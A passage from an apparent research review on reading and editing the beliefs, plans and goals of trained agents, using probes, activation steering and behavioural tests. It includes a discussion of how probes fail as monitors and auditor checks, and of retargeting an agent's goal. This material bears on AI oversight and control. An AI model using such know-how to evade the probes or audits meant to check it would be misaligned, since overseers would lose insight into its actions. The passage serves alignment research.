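The two groups learned different decision rules. Wu and colleagues compared the groups' choices on 1,024 histories where the planner and the one-step rule disagree. They also fitted linear probes for the posterior, using 20,000 histories, and tested the probes on unseen tasks.

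| Measure | Rewarded for the outcome | Rewarded for one-step progress |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the posterior | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Error in the update after a new result | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| Change in action when the evidence is reordered | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Change in action when remaining calls rise from 2 to 4 | 0.187 | 0.021 |
| Agreement with the planner | 88.7% | 11.4% |
| Agreement with the one-step rule | 8.1% | 86.5% |

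Probe errors are given as fractions of the target's typical spread, and changes in action as total variation distances. To check the update, Wu and colleagues applied Bayes' theorem to the probe's reading before a tool result and compared the outcome with the reading afterwards. The posterior was about equally easy to decode in both groups, but the groups made opposite choices. With the evidence held fixed, giving the agent more remaining calls changed the planner-like networks' actions almost as much as it changed the exact planner's (0.204), and barely changed the others'.

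Two further results link the difference to the objective. When Wu and colleagues designed a step-by-step reward that leaves the best overall plan unchanged, the trained networks agreed with the planner 87.9% of the time. They also varied how much credit an action received for later progress, and the networks switched from one-step choices to planning when that credit was between 50% and 70%. The difference in behaviour also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, after they fine-tuned it on tools described in words.

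Reordering the evidence partly fills a gap in the newsvendor test, because it changes the history while keeping the posterior the same. The actions hardly changed. However, this is a mild test because both orders contain the same results, so a network that kept a tally of every result would pass without computing a posterior. A stricter test would compare two different sets of results that imply the same posterior.

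### Why this falls short of retargeting

Retargeting requires a belief that can serve more than one goal. Wu and colleagues' probes are consistent with such a belief, because training on a different reward changed the networks' choices but left the belief about as readable as before. The posterior was also readable in the one-step networks. Otherwise, there would be little hope of making a one-step network plan by giving it a new decision rule.

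But Wu and colleagues compared separately trained networks, whereas retargeting means changing one network. Each network can store the posterior along its own directions in activation space, and its later layers adapt to that format during training. Similar probe errors show that some linear map can extract the posterior in both groups. They don't show that one network's decision layers could work with another's activations, or that the decision layers use the particular trace the probe finds. A more direct test would freeze a one-step network up to the layer where the posterior is readable, retrain only the rest on the final outcome, and check whether the network starts to plan.

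Both rewards also depend on identifying the same hidden target, so neither gives the network a reason to drop part of the posterior. The pricing example was less favourable, because revenue-maximising prices can be found without knowing the size of the market. A comparable reward in the tool task would be one for naming only which pair of targets contains the right one. A network trained on that reward could ignore the difference within each pair, and might then lack the information needed to retarget it to finding the exact target.

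The verifier also complicates probing because, in the main experiment, it underweights evidence by raising every likelihood to the power 0.75. Suppose two targets start out even and the results favour one of them by nine to one. The exact posterior is 0.90, but the verifier's belief is only 0.84. A network trained on the verifier's scores can use the first number to predict what a tool will return and the second to predict how the verifier will judge it. In log odds, each belief is the prior plus a multiple of the same evidence term. If the network stores the prior and the evidence separately, a linear probe can compute either belief from them. A probe could therefore recover 0.90 accurately from a network that uses 0.84 to choose its answer.

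Wu and colleagues controlled for the possibility that the probe was computing the posterior itself rather than reading it from the network. The probe's error was 0.013 in networks trained to copy the exact planner's choices, and 1.000 in an untrained network of the same design, which is no better than guessing the average. Shuffling the tool results between histories raised the error to 1.153. They still conclude that probes do not identify a unique internal algorithm.

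### Reading the situation before the decision

A language model that reasons in words before it acts spreads its computation over the text it writes as well as over its layers, and a probe can be applied along that text. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) does this with Qwen3-8B, a language model that can answer either directly or after written reasoning. Qwen3-8B is not a decision transformer, but its task in the study has a similar structure. The model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The conversations contain five kinds of gap that an assistant might fill, such as a factual error or an undefined concept.

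Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe identified the kind of gap with an accuracy of 0.506, averaged over the five kinds. Chance is 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. The probe's accuracy fell to 0.335 by the end of the reasoning.

The model's decision to speak or stay silent showed the opposite pattern. Mendi and Bent measured how well a probe could separate the two outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning, barely above the 0.631 of a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation. Its score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent sampled only four points along the reasoning, so the rise could have begun at any time in the last quarter.

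The two-step picture predicts this order, which would let an auditor read how the model represents the situation before it makes the decision. But the kind of gap is a property of the conversation, so decoding it early may show only that the model encodes what the text says. At the end of the reasoning, a probe may just pick up what the model has recently written. Mendi and Bent acknowledge that decodability does not establish use. In a separate test, they cut the reasoning short or replaced part of it with neutral filler, and found that its content had a modest effect on the decision.

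The order also depended on training. After the same model was fine-tuned to output only the decision, a probe could read that decision from the prompt with a score of 0.997. The fine-tuned model also made better decisions, scoring 0.620 compared with 0.536 before, on a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight. But the training removed the interval in which an auditor could have intervened.

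Another of their checks bears on using a probe as a permanent monitor. Most of the probes used short, reconstructed conversations. The overall pattern was similar on full conversations, but a probe trained on the short ones performed near chance on the full ones, even though the information was still there. An auditor who relies on a probe fitted to training-like histories could face the same failure in unfamiliar conditions, when a wrong inference is most likely.

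### Readable and unused

Shai and colleagues (2024) provide an especially clear case of a readable belief. As *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes it, they trained a four-layer transformer to predict symbols from a process that moves between three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state. These probabilities add to one, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. Linear probes recovered the triangle from the network's activations almost perfectly. The setting is simpler than a decision task because the network has no goal and only predicts. The hidden state also changes from step to step, unlike an environment.

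Shai and colleagues used probes to find directions in the network's activations, but did not test whether the network uses these directions. Emneby and colleagues tested this on the same trained network. They fitted probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, then used each probe to edit the activations so that the probe's reading changed from one belief to another. If the network uses these directions, its predictions should change to the ones that the new belief implies.

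Edits made with an ordinary least-squares probe, which minimises prediction error, had almost no effect on the network's predictions. The probe read the belief with a mean squared error of 0.000095, but after the edits the predictions missed their targets by 0.214. A ridge probe read the belief about 40 times less accurately, at 0.0040, but steered the network far better, with an error of 0.0020 after the edits. Distributed alignment search, which searches directly for the directions whose replacement changes the output as intended, achieved a similar error of 0.0019.

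Their explanation comes from the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction in the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

λ is the ridge penalty, n is the number of samples, and an ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the belief, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The ordinary probe gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10. Setting λ/n to 0.01 changes the weights to about 0.50 and 0.10. In the belief network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and swapping activations along such directions did not affect the output.

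Testing a probe on new data doesn't reliably reveal the problem. On held-out sequences, the ordinary probe read the belief about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe but still had no effect on the predictions. Emneby and colleagues found a similar contrast when they probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. They swapped the probed component between two people and checked whether the predicted decade followed. The error was 13.7 with the ordinary probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the best ridge probe. In this case, held-out data did reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

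They recommend choosing the penalty by measuring the effect of interventions. Too large a penalty also spoils steering, and even the best ridge probes gave only partial control. Their evidence comes from one small network and one language model. Their theory applies to probes for continuous quantities, such as a slope or a price, but not to probes for categories, such as the type of demand or the kind of gap in a conversation.

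This affects how far the earlier probe results can be trusted. Wang and colleagues judged their probes by prediction error alone. Wu and colleagues used ridge probes, but they chose the penalty within their training histories, and the interventions they describe change the prompt rather than editing the activations directly. Both studies report prediction error, which was a misleading measure in the belief network because the most accurate probe there was the useless one.

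A probe may also give the correct answer when the network acts on a wrong one. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to predict the true demand parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained theirs to predict the posterior that a perfect reasoner would hold. A network that prices for the wrong market may still carry the sales record in its activations, and a probe trained on either target could work out the right answer from that record. The manager would then read "sensitive" from the probe while the network set its price for a loyal market. To catch the mistake, she needs a reading of what the network acts on, which only an intervention can confirm.

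Such a confirmation was possible in the belief network. Emneby and colleagues used the ridge probe to move the network to a chosen belief, and it produced roughly the predictions which that belief implies. They could check this because they knew the correct output for every belief. In the pricing task, the Bayes-optimal rule gives the correct price for every belief, so a similar test could overwrite the network's belief and check whether its price moves to the correct one.

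## Behavioural tests of when the wrong environment is inferred

Researchers can also test what a network has inferred by looking only at its actions. If the actions come from a Bayesian belief about the environment, some changes to the history should not affect them. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, turned this idea into statistical tests for decision-pretrained transformers. (This is not the group that proposed the decision transformer in 2021.) Other work explains three ways in which a model can end up acting on the wrong environment, and each needs a different check.

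### Two conditions that every posterior sampler meets

Lee and colleagues show that under some conditions a DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one environment from its posterior and takes the best action for it. The theory assumes a sufficiently expressive network and unlimited training data, so Chen, Du and colleagues asked whether networks trained in practice behave this way. They count a network as a posterior sampler if its probability of choosing action a after history D has the form

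π(a | D) = Σ K(a | e) × P(e | D)

The sum runs over environments e, P(e | D) is the posterior under some prior, and K is a decision rule that does not depend on the history. If K always picks the best action in e, the result is Thompson sampling, the classic form of posterior sampling. The definition only constrains outputs, so a network could satisfy it without computing a posterior.

The first condition that follows from the definition is that two histories with the same sufficient statistic must give the same action probabilities. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything the history reveals about the environment. Chen, Du and colleagues tested this condition on bandits, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. If the rewards are normally distributed with a known variance, the sufficient statistic is the number of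 pulls and the total reward for each arm. Neither the order of the pulls nor the way an arm's total is divided among its pulls should then affect the action probabilities.

The second condition is the martingale property. When further experience is sampled from a model's own predictions, the model's action probabilities after that experience must on average equal its current ones. Suppose a model picks the left arm 60% of the time, and the next sampled reward would change this to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The average is 60%, as required. If the two values were 90% and 50%, the average would be 70%, so the model should already be picking the left arm 70% of the time.

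### Violations in three models

Chen, Du and colleagues trained three small networks. The ordinary DPT predicts only the best arm, so it can't generate rewards and only the first test can be run on it. Two variants do predict rewards: DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next choice and reward in records of Thompson sampling. The test environments were Gaussian bandits (five arms with normally distributed rewards), Bernoulli bandits (five arms with rewards of 0 or 1) and linear bandits (ten arms whose average rewards all depend on the same two unknown numbers).

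For the first test, they took 5,000 environments with one history each and changed each history in one of two ways, either sorting it from lowest to highest reward or replacing each arm's rewards with that arm's average plus noise that summed to zero. They then tested whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero. For the martingale test, they generated 5,000 continuations from a single starting history in each setting.

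All three models failed every version of the first test. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT passed only two, both in Bernoulli bandits. Yet GDPT's total regret in Gaussian bandits closely followed that of Thompson sampling, so a model can have regret similar to a posterior sampler's even if it does not sample from the posterior.

Many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with 5,000 samples even a small shift can produce a tiny p-value. Chen, Du and colleagues do not convert the p-values into effect sizes, but we can do so using the formula for their test statistic, T² = N × d², where N is the number of samples and d is the average change relative to how much the change varies between samples. The table gives d for five of the tests.

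| Test | p-value | d |
|---|---|---|
| DPT, Gaussian, supplied history of 50 pulls, sorted | 3 × 10⁻¹¹² | 0.32 |
| DPT, Gaussian, supplied history of 50 pulls, rewards replaced | 7 × 10⁻²³⁰ | 0.46 |
| DPT, Gaussian, self-collected history of 50 pulls, rewards replaced | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | above 0.53 |
| DPT, linear, self-collected history of 25 pulls, rewards replaced | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |
| GDPT, Bernoulli, martingale test with 100 imagined pulls after 50 real ones | 0.099 | 0.04 |

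For any one arm, the average shift is at most d times the standard deviation of that arm's change. With a d of 0.32, the average shift is at most a third of a percentage point if sorting typically moves the arm's probability by one point in either direction, but it could exceed six points if sorting typically moves the probability by 20. The p-values can't be used to tell these cases apart or to detect changes that cancel out across histories. An auditor would care about those changes too, so she needs the typical change for a single history, which Wu and colleagues measured when they reordered the evidence in their tool task.

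### What the violations imply about an internal belief

The clean split requires the same action probabilities whenever two histories lead to the same posterior, so the failures on the first test rule out an exact posterior combined with a separate rule. The model could still have a separate estimate that is slightly wrong. For example, a shop that gives too much weight to recent sales would fail the sorting test, but a manager could still read its estimate of demand and correct it.

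The altered histories were also unlike those in training. The standard deviation of rewards in the Gaussian bandits was 0.3, while that of the replacement noise was about 0.58 before centring. A sorted history, with all the worst rewards first, would almost never occur naturally. Training does little to constrain a network's behaviour on such inputs, so a model could behave like a posterior sampler on ordinary histories and still fail on the altered ones.

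Sensitivity to order does not explain all the failures. Chen, Du and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the history could not affect the output. Both models still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

An agent can fail the martingale test even if it cleanly separates inference from action and its beliefs are perfect. In the earlier example, an agent with the same beliefs that always picks the likelier arm would now pick the left arm 100% of the time. After the next reward, it would pick that arm either always or never, which averages 50%, so it would fail the test. The test suits a DPT better because the cross-entropy loss trains it to sample actions according to its beliefs about which is best.

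Even a perfectly trained DPT′ would also fail this test, because it learns rewards only for the best arm. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Arm 1 pays out 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second, while arm 2 pays out half the time in both. DPT′ picks arm 1 half the time and then predicts a payout with probability 0.9, because arm 1 is the best arm only in the first environment. An imagined payout raises its belief in the first environment to 0.9, and imagining no payout lowers it to 0.1, for an average of 0.82. When it picks arm 2, the belief stays at 0.5. The overall average is therefore 0.66 instead of 0.5. GDPT learns the rewards that followed Thompson sampling's own choices, so a failed test is better evidence of an inference error.

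### The model's own action as evidence

In this example, DPT′ treats its choice of arm 1 as a sign that arm 1 is good. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general form of this error. In the paper's scenario, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. The training records contain the expert's choice and the contents of the box, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly learns that the box the expert opens always holds the prize.

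At deployment, nothing in the model's input shows where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say the left one. It then treats this choice as the expert's. The expert opens the left box only if the prize is there, so the model assigns probability one to finding the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

In symbols, the model updates its belief about the environment e after action a and result o by

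P(e | a, o) ∝ P(e) × P(a | e) × P(o | e, a)

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would choose a in environment e. It belongs in the formula when the expert acts, but should be dropped when the model acts without knowing what the expert knows, because the model's choice then carries no information about e. Ortega and colleagues call this treating the action as an intervention.

The error can persist despite contrary evidence. In a second example, one of five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts with a belief of 0.20 in each arm, tries arm 3 and gets nothing. The failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best arm, so the belief in arm 3 should fall to about 0.08. But the model also counts its own choice as evidence, at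 six to one in favour of arm 3, so the belief rises to 0.33.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds with the faulty update, where arm 1 was the best arm. In one run, the model chose arm 3 in 19 rounds and got five payouts, without ever trying arm 1. In another it mostly chose arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. With the correct update, the model was mostly choosing arm 1 by the end of all three runs. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

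Whether a decision transformer makes this error depends on who produced its training records. Random behaviour is equally likely in every environment, so the middle factor cancels out for a DPT trained on random records. Lin and colleagues likewise find that the rule a DPT learns to imitate does not depend on which algorithm collected the records, because in their framework that algorithm sees only the history. But Lee and colleagues also allow records of expert demonstrations. If a manager who knew her customers had set the recorded prices, a price of 10 would indicate a loyal market, and a model that happened to charge 10 could treat its own price as evidence that the market was loyal. The next day's sales would probably correct this mistake, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations are this informative.

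Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, report the error in decision transformers they trained on simple games. They measure the potential for this error by how far the expert's choices given the hidden information diverge from its choices overall. The divergence is one bit in the box example and zero when the hidden information does not influence the expert. A larger model or more of the same data would not help, because the model already predicts the expert correctly. Retraining the models on their own actions reduced the error, because those actions did not reflect the hidden information.

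### Luck mistaken for control

The 2021 decision transformer also receives a requested return, which can cause a similar error. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In the training records, every episode that returned 10 contains the gamble. When a user requests 10, the model therefore gambles and gets an average return of 1, although the safe action would have returned 5.

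Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain that the action that usually preceded a return may not have been a good way to obtain it. They prove that, with unlimited data, the model can reliably achieve a target only if, given the actions, knowing that an episode reached the target reveals nothing further about how chance events turned out. A request for 5 meets this condition, but the request for 10 fails it because the gamble wins 10% of the time overall and 100% of the time in episodes that returned 10.

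Their own test has a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose money on average. The records contain each action equally often. Among episodes that returned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used a gamble that averages −2.5, so a model that requests 1 and imitates these episodes earns

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

A trained decision transformer earned −0.02 at its best target, while a standard offline method that estimates the value of each action earned the full 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the decision transformer won about 57% of games and the value-based method won 70%. Increasing the decision transformer's data from 250,000 to 5 million frames did not help.

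In the gamble, the model may estimate the odds correctly and still act as if it will win. When the environment is hidden, the requested return can also distort the inferred environment, as the $132 target did in the first pricing example. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a target is also an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about the task.

Conditioning on success can also make a model too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game where a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, hearts on the first turn win half the time, and anything else loses. Random players who start with diamonds win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose hearts on a later turn. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with hearts. A model trained on random play and conditioned on winning also starts with hearts two-thirds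 of the time, even though it would finish the diamond sequence correctly. This error comes from a wrong inference about the player rather than the environment.

These failures are easy to overlook because most standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning involve little randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three conditions under which return conditioning finds the best policy: the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return has a unique best action. Some architectures, such as the one in *ACT* (2024) by Gao, Wu and colleagues, correct for luck by replacing the return with an estimate that averages over random outcomes.

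### Environments outside the training range

A model can also infer the wrong environment because training never included the right one. In the earlier example, the shop considers only E1 (demand of 1 − p) and E2 (1 − 2p), but the real market is 1 − 4p. If daily sales are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shop charges 0.20 and sells 0.2 units, that result is six standard deviations below the 0.8 expected under E1 and four below the 0.6 expected under E2. Both environments explain the result very poorly, but it is about 22,000 times more likely under E2, so a Bayesian shop becomes almost certain of E2.

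The shop then charges 0.25 and sells nothing. The best price would have been 0.125. E2 predicted sales of 0.5 and E1 predicted 0.75, so the failure makes the shop even more certain of E2. A manager could not tell from the shop's confidence that something is wrong, because it measures only how much better one candidate is than the other.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar hypothesis about early models that generalised poorly. The network may match a new task to the most similar training tasks and act as if it were in one of them. This would fit the poorer results that Wang and colleagues found in strongly shifted markets.

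Some newer models seem to do better. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, report strong performance outside the training range for a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It trains a transformer only on random decision problems and then tests it on a small grid with a cliff. After every 20 steps, the transformer updates a set of numbers that determine how the agent acts, while its weights stay fixed. The agent's policy still improves on this new task.

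A network that has learned a general rule for improving its policy doesn't have to choose among the environments in its training data. It tracks which actions work rather than which environment it is in. This could make it more robust, but also harder to audit, because action values depend on the goal and may not identify the environment.

### Checks before the next action

No single check covers all three routes. The table shows when each of four checks would catch the error before the next action.

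| Check | Own action as evidence | Requested return as evidence | Environment outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate from the same history | Yes, if it does not treat actions as clues | Yes, if it does not use the requested return | Only if it allows for other environments |
| Comparison with the model's own actions removed as evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Prediction error on the last observation | Only after a surprising result | Only after a surprising result | Yes, if the candidates predict poorly |
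| Novelty test | Rarely at first | Only if the request is unusual | Yes, if the history looks unusual |

An independent estimate requires a second model of how observations arise. This is easy to build in the pricing task, where the manager can fit a demand curve to the sales record, but hard for a robot or a video game. The second model must also avoid the first model's mistake about its own actions, which another network trained on the same expert records would probably repeat. For the gamble, the manager also needs an estimate of each action's average payoff, because both models may agree on the odds. Even then, scarce data can mislead her. If the records contain only one gamble, there is a 10% chance that it won and that the gamble's average payoff appears to be 10.

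A simple way to test whether a model treats its own actions as evidence is to compare its belief just before and just after it chooses, while the result is still unknown. In a fixed environment the choice alone should not change the belief, but in the box example the belief jumps from 0.5 to 1. The test takes little work if the belief is readable, but it needs a probe that tracks what the network acts on and a point in the input between the action and its result. The 2021 model has such a point, but the bandit DPTs of Chen, Du and colleagues combine each action and reward into a single token.

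Deleting past actions from the record is a poor substitute. Ortega and colleagues stress that a network must learn separately how to process an action as evidence and as an intervention, so a network that was never trained on incomplete records may respond unpredictably to them. An action can also leave traces in later observations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a driving model whose observations include the brake light on the dashboard. In the training data the light correlates with further braking, so the model may brake because the light is on. Removing the braking action from the record would leave the light in the observations.

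Prediction error is the easiest check to add if the model already forecasts observations. It would have flagged the 1 − 4p market after one sale, when even the better candidate was off by four standard deviations. But it comes too late for the first action, and it misses any market where demand at the current price is close to what a candidate predicts. If real demand is 0.75 − p, the shop sells half a unit at a price of 0.25, as E2 predicts. The forecasts therefore look accurate as long as the shop charges 0.25, although the best price is 0.375.

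The alarm threshold involves a trade-off too. With normally distributed noise, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off by chance in 0.27% of periods. Over 500 periods, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74%. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that prediction errors tend to grow later in an episode, especially near its end or when a robot touches something, so this ordinary trend may also cause false alarms. The paper uses a comparison in which the shared trend cancels out. A manager could do something similar by comparing each error with typical errors at the same stage of normal episodes.

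A novelty test checks whether the history as a whole resembles the training histories. It can combine several small anomalies that would not trigger an alarm individually, but it requires access to the training data or a model of it. It also flags harmless differences. Lee and colleagues trained DPTs on bandits with a single noise level and found that they could handle other levels, so an alarm for unfamiliar noise would often stop a model that was working properly.

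The martingale property provides another check that doesn't require knowing the true environment, and researchers have mostly tried it on language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's earlier belief predicts the direction of its next update. Suppose beliefs of 0.8 rise to 0.85 on average and beliefs of 0.2 fall to 0.15. The slope of the change against the earlier belief is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, whereas a Bayesian reasoner's would be zero. A positive slope indicates that the model is entrenching its existing beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a related test to a model's successive predictions as it extends its own text, and cites earlier experiments in which language models violated the property. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) used a different measure of consistency with the theorem and found that larger and more capable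 models in five families did better.

These tests check how beliefs change, not whether they are true. A shop that is certain of E2 in the 1 − 4p market would pass the martingale test because its belief no longer changes. The tests also need many cases to reveal a pattern, so they are better suited to evaluating a model before deployment than to stopping a particular action.

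## Intervention experiments that change a trained agent's goal

The theoretical guarantee for retargeting covered the agent's belief about its environment, but not where a decision rule for the new goal would come from. One proposal is to find a general-purpose planner inside the network and give it a new target. Several research groups have since redirected trained agents by editing their activations. But an edit can redirect an agent without changing its goal, so researchers need to check what the edit altered in each experiment.

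### Retargeting an internal search

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, sets out the proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* under the slogan "just retarget the search". It rests on two assumptions. The first, natural abstractions, is that the AI develops an internal concept that matches what people want it to aim for, such as the user's intention. The second, retargetable search, is that the AI chooses actions through an internal search process that would work for many goals. With good enough tools for understanding networks, people would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept.

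Wentworth thinks people would probably have to express the target in the AI's internal language rather than find it there ready-made. They would also have to repeat the retargeting during training, while the search is still forming. The method doesn't help people choose the right target, and he doesn't consider it robust enough for a superintelligence. But he argues that it would eliminate the inner alignment problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its developers chose.

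A commenter on the post, who also thought the method needed better tools than its rivals, objected that searches rely on shortcuts that may suit only the old goal. No system can examine every possible plan. It might generate ten and pick the best, in which case most of the effort goes into generating them. Suppose the shop in the loyal market, where a price of p sells 10 − p/2 units, compares only the prices 9, 10 and 11, because prices near 10 bring in the most revenue. If its goal changes to selling eight units, it will choose 9 and sell 5.5 units, because it never considers the right price, which is 4.

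The discussion then turned to A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* first explores the positions with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance remaining, called the heuristic. The commenter argued that a powerful heuristic is very specific to its goal. Suppose an agent has memorised how many steps separate each square of a 10 × 10 grid from an exit at (9, 9). It ranks (5, 5), eight steps away, ahead of (5, 0), 13 steps away. If the exit moves to (9, 0), then (5, 0) is only four steps away and (5, 5) is nine, so the old estimates rank the two squares in the wrong order.

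Wentworth replied that a general search process could generate its own heuristics. In a maze, for example, it could solve the easier problem of travel without walls and use the answer, the straight-line distance, as a heuristic for travel between any two points. An agent that computes distances this way needs only the coordinates of the new exit. He added that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. He also expects a general search to call itself on subproblems, so retargeting should change only the outermost call. The commenter accepted that a trained system could work like this, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

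Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics for winning. Those heuristics would be of little use for any other goal, and retargeting the engine would probably require recomputing its tables of endgame positions. One reply was that general systems pose the greatest risk, not specialised ones like Stockfish. The commenter answered that even a general system will be better at some tasks than others. After retargeting, it might pursue human values much less efficiently than its old goal, and lose out to systems that still had their original goals.

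### Goals, plans and beliefs

Suppose an agent always walks to a red square, but walks to a blue one after researchers edit its activations. The edit may have changed its goal, so that it now seeks blue. It may have changed a belief, so that the agent still seeks red but thinks the red square is where the blue one is. Or it may have changed only the agent's plan, so that it follows a new route with the same goal and beliefs about the grid. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the grid while keeping the edit in place.

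| What the edit changed | Response if the blue square moves | Response if a wall blocks the route |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goes to the blue square's new position | Finds another way |
| Belief about the red square's position | Goes to the blue square's old position | Finds another way |
| Plan | Follows the same route | Gets stuck or abandons the route |

Changing the shop's belief from "loyal" to "sensitive" lowers the price from 10 to 5, much as a new sales target would, but the shop is still trying to maximise revenue. It now expects to sell five units but sells 7.5, so the sales figures will move its belief back towards "loyal" unless someone repeats the edit. Sales figures would not reverse a change of goal, because they are evidence about the market rather than about what the shop's goal should be.

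In 2023, Turner and colleagues steered a maze-solving network toward a new location by editing its activations, an early demonstration that people can redirect a trained agent without retraining it. The new path alone does not show that the network's goal changed, because a network that is wrong about where its old target is can take the same path.

### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited the plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network, not a transformer, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning algorithm. Each layer stores 32 numbers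 for every square of the board, so researchers can look up what the network records about a particular square.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Across the whole board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, which they interpret as the agent's plan. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan predicted its later actions more accurately.

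To edit the plan, they took the vector that a probe uses to recognise a label, such as "never" or "from the left", and added it to the stored numbers for a square:

new activations = old activations + probe vector for the label

The experiment used 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short option. The edit added the probe vector for "never" to the squares of the short option at every step. It also added the vector for a direction at the start of the long option, until the agent or the box had passed that square. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level using the long option. The table compares the probe vectors with random vectors of similar size.

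| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have steered the agent fairly often. The probe vectors' advantage is therefore less certain for the box's route at layer 1 than at layer 3. Weak edits had little effect, while very strong ones made the agent fail, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

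The Sokoban probes found directions that influence behaviour, unlike the most accurate probe in Emneby and colleagues' belief network. Four steps after an edit, the decoded plan followed the long option well beyond the edited squares, which suggests the network had built a new plan around the edit.

But this edit changed only the agent's plan. The agent still pushed every box onto a target, by a different route. In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues used edits to help the agent reach the goal it already had. They built 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, which blocks the corridor, and fails. Without extra computing time, it solves none of these levels. Adding a label for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way,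 enabled it to solve levels it would otherwise fail.

At layer 2, the label for stepping into the corridor worked very well, but the label for the box worked no better than a random vector. The box label was much more successful at layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its planned steps and its planned pushes at or just after layer 2. If so, editing one part of a plan can correct the rest only if the edit comes before this check.

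Retargeting would mean giving the agent a different goal, such as clearing all the boxes off the targets. Its planning method suggests that this would be difficult. Bush and colleagues found that it extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, a method they describe as especially well suited to Sokoban. A search that starts from the targets has part of the goal built into it, as the heuristics objection predicts. Changing which squares the network registers as targets might redirect the search, but that would be a belief edit, and the agent would still look for ways to push boxes onto targets.

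The search does adapt to changes in the environment. In examples where the researchers blocked a planned route with a new wall, the agent found another. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes switched and sometimes kept the old plan. It also planned routes in levels with five or six boxes, although all its training levels had four. However, the experiments provide no evidence that the agent could use this search to pursue a new goal.

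### Moving the goal square inside a language model

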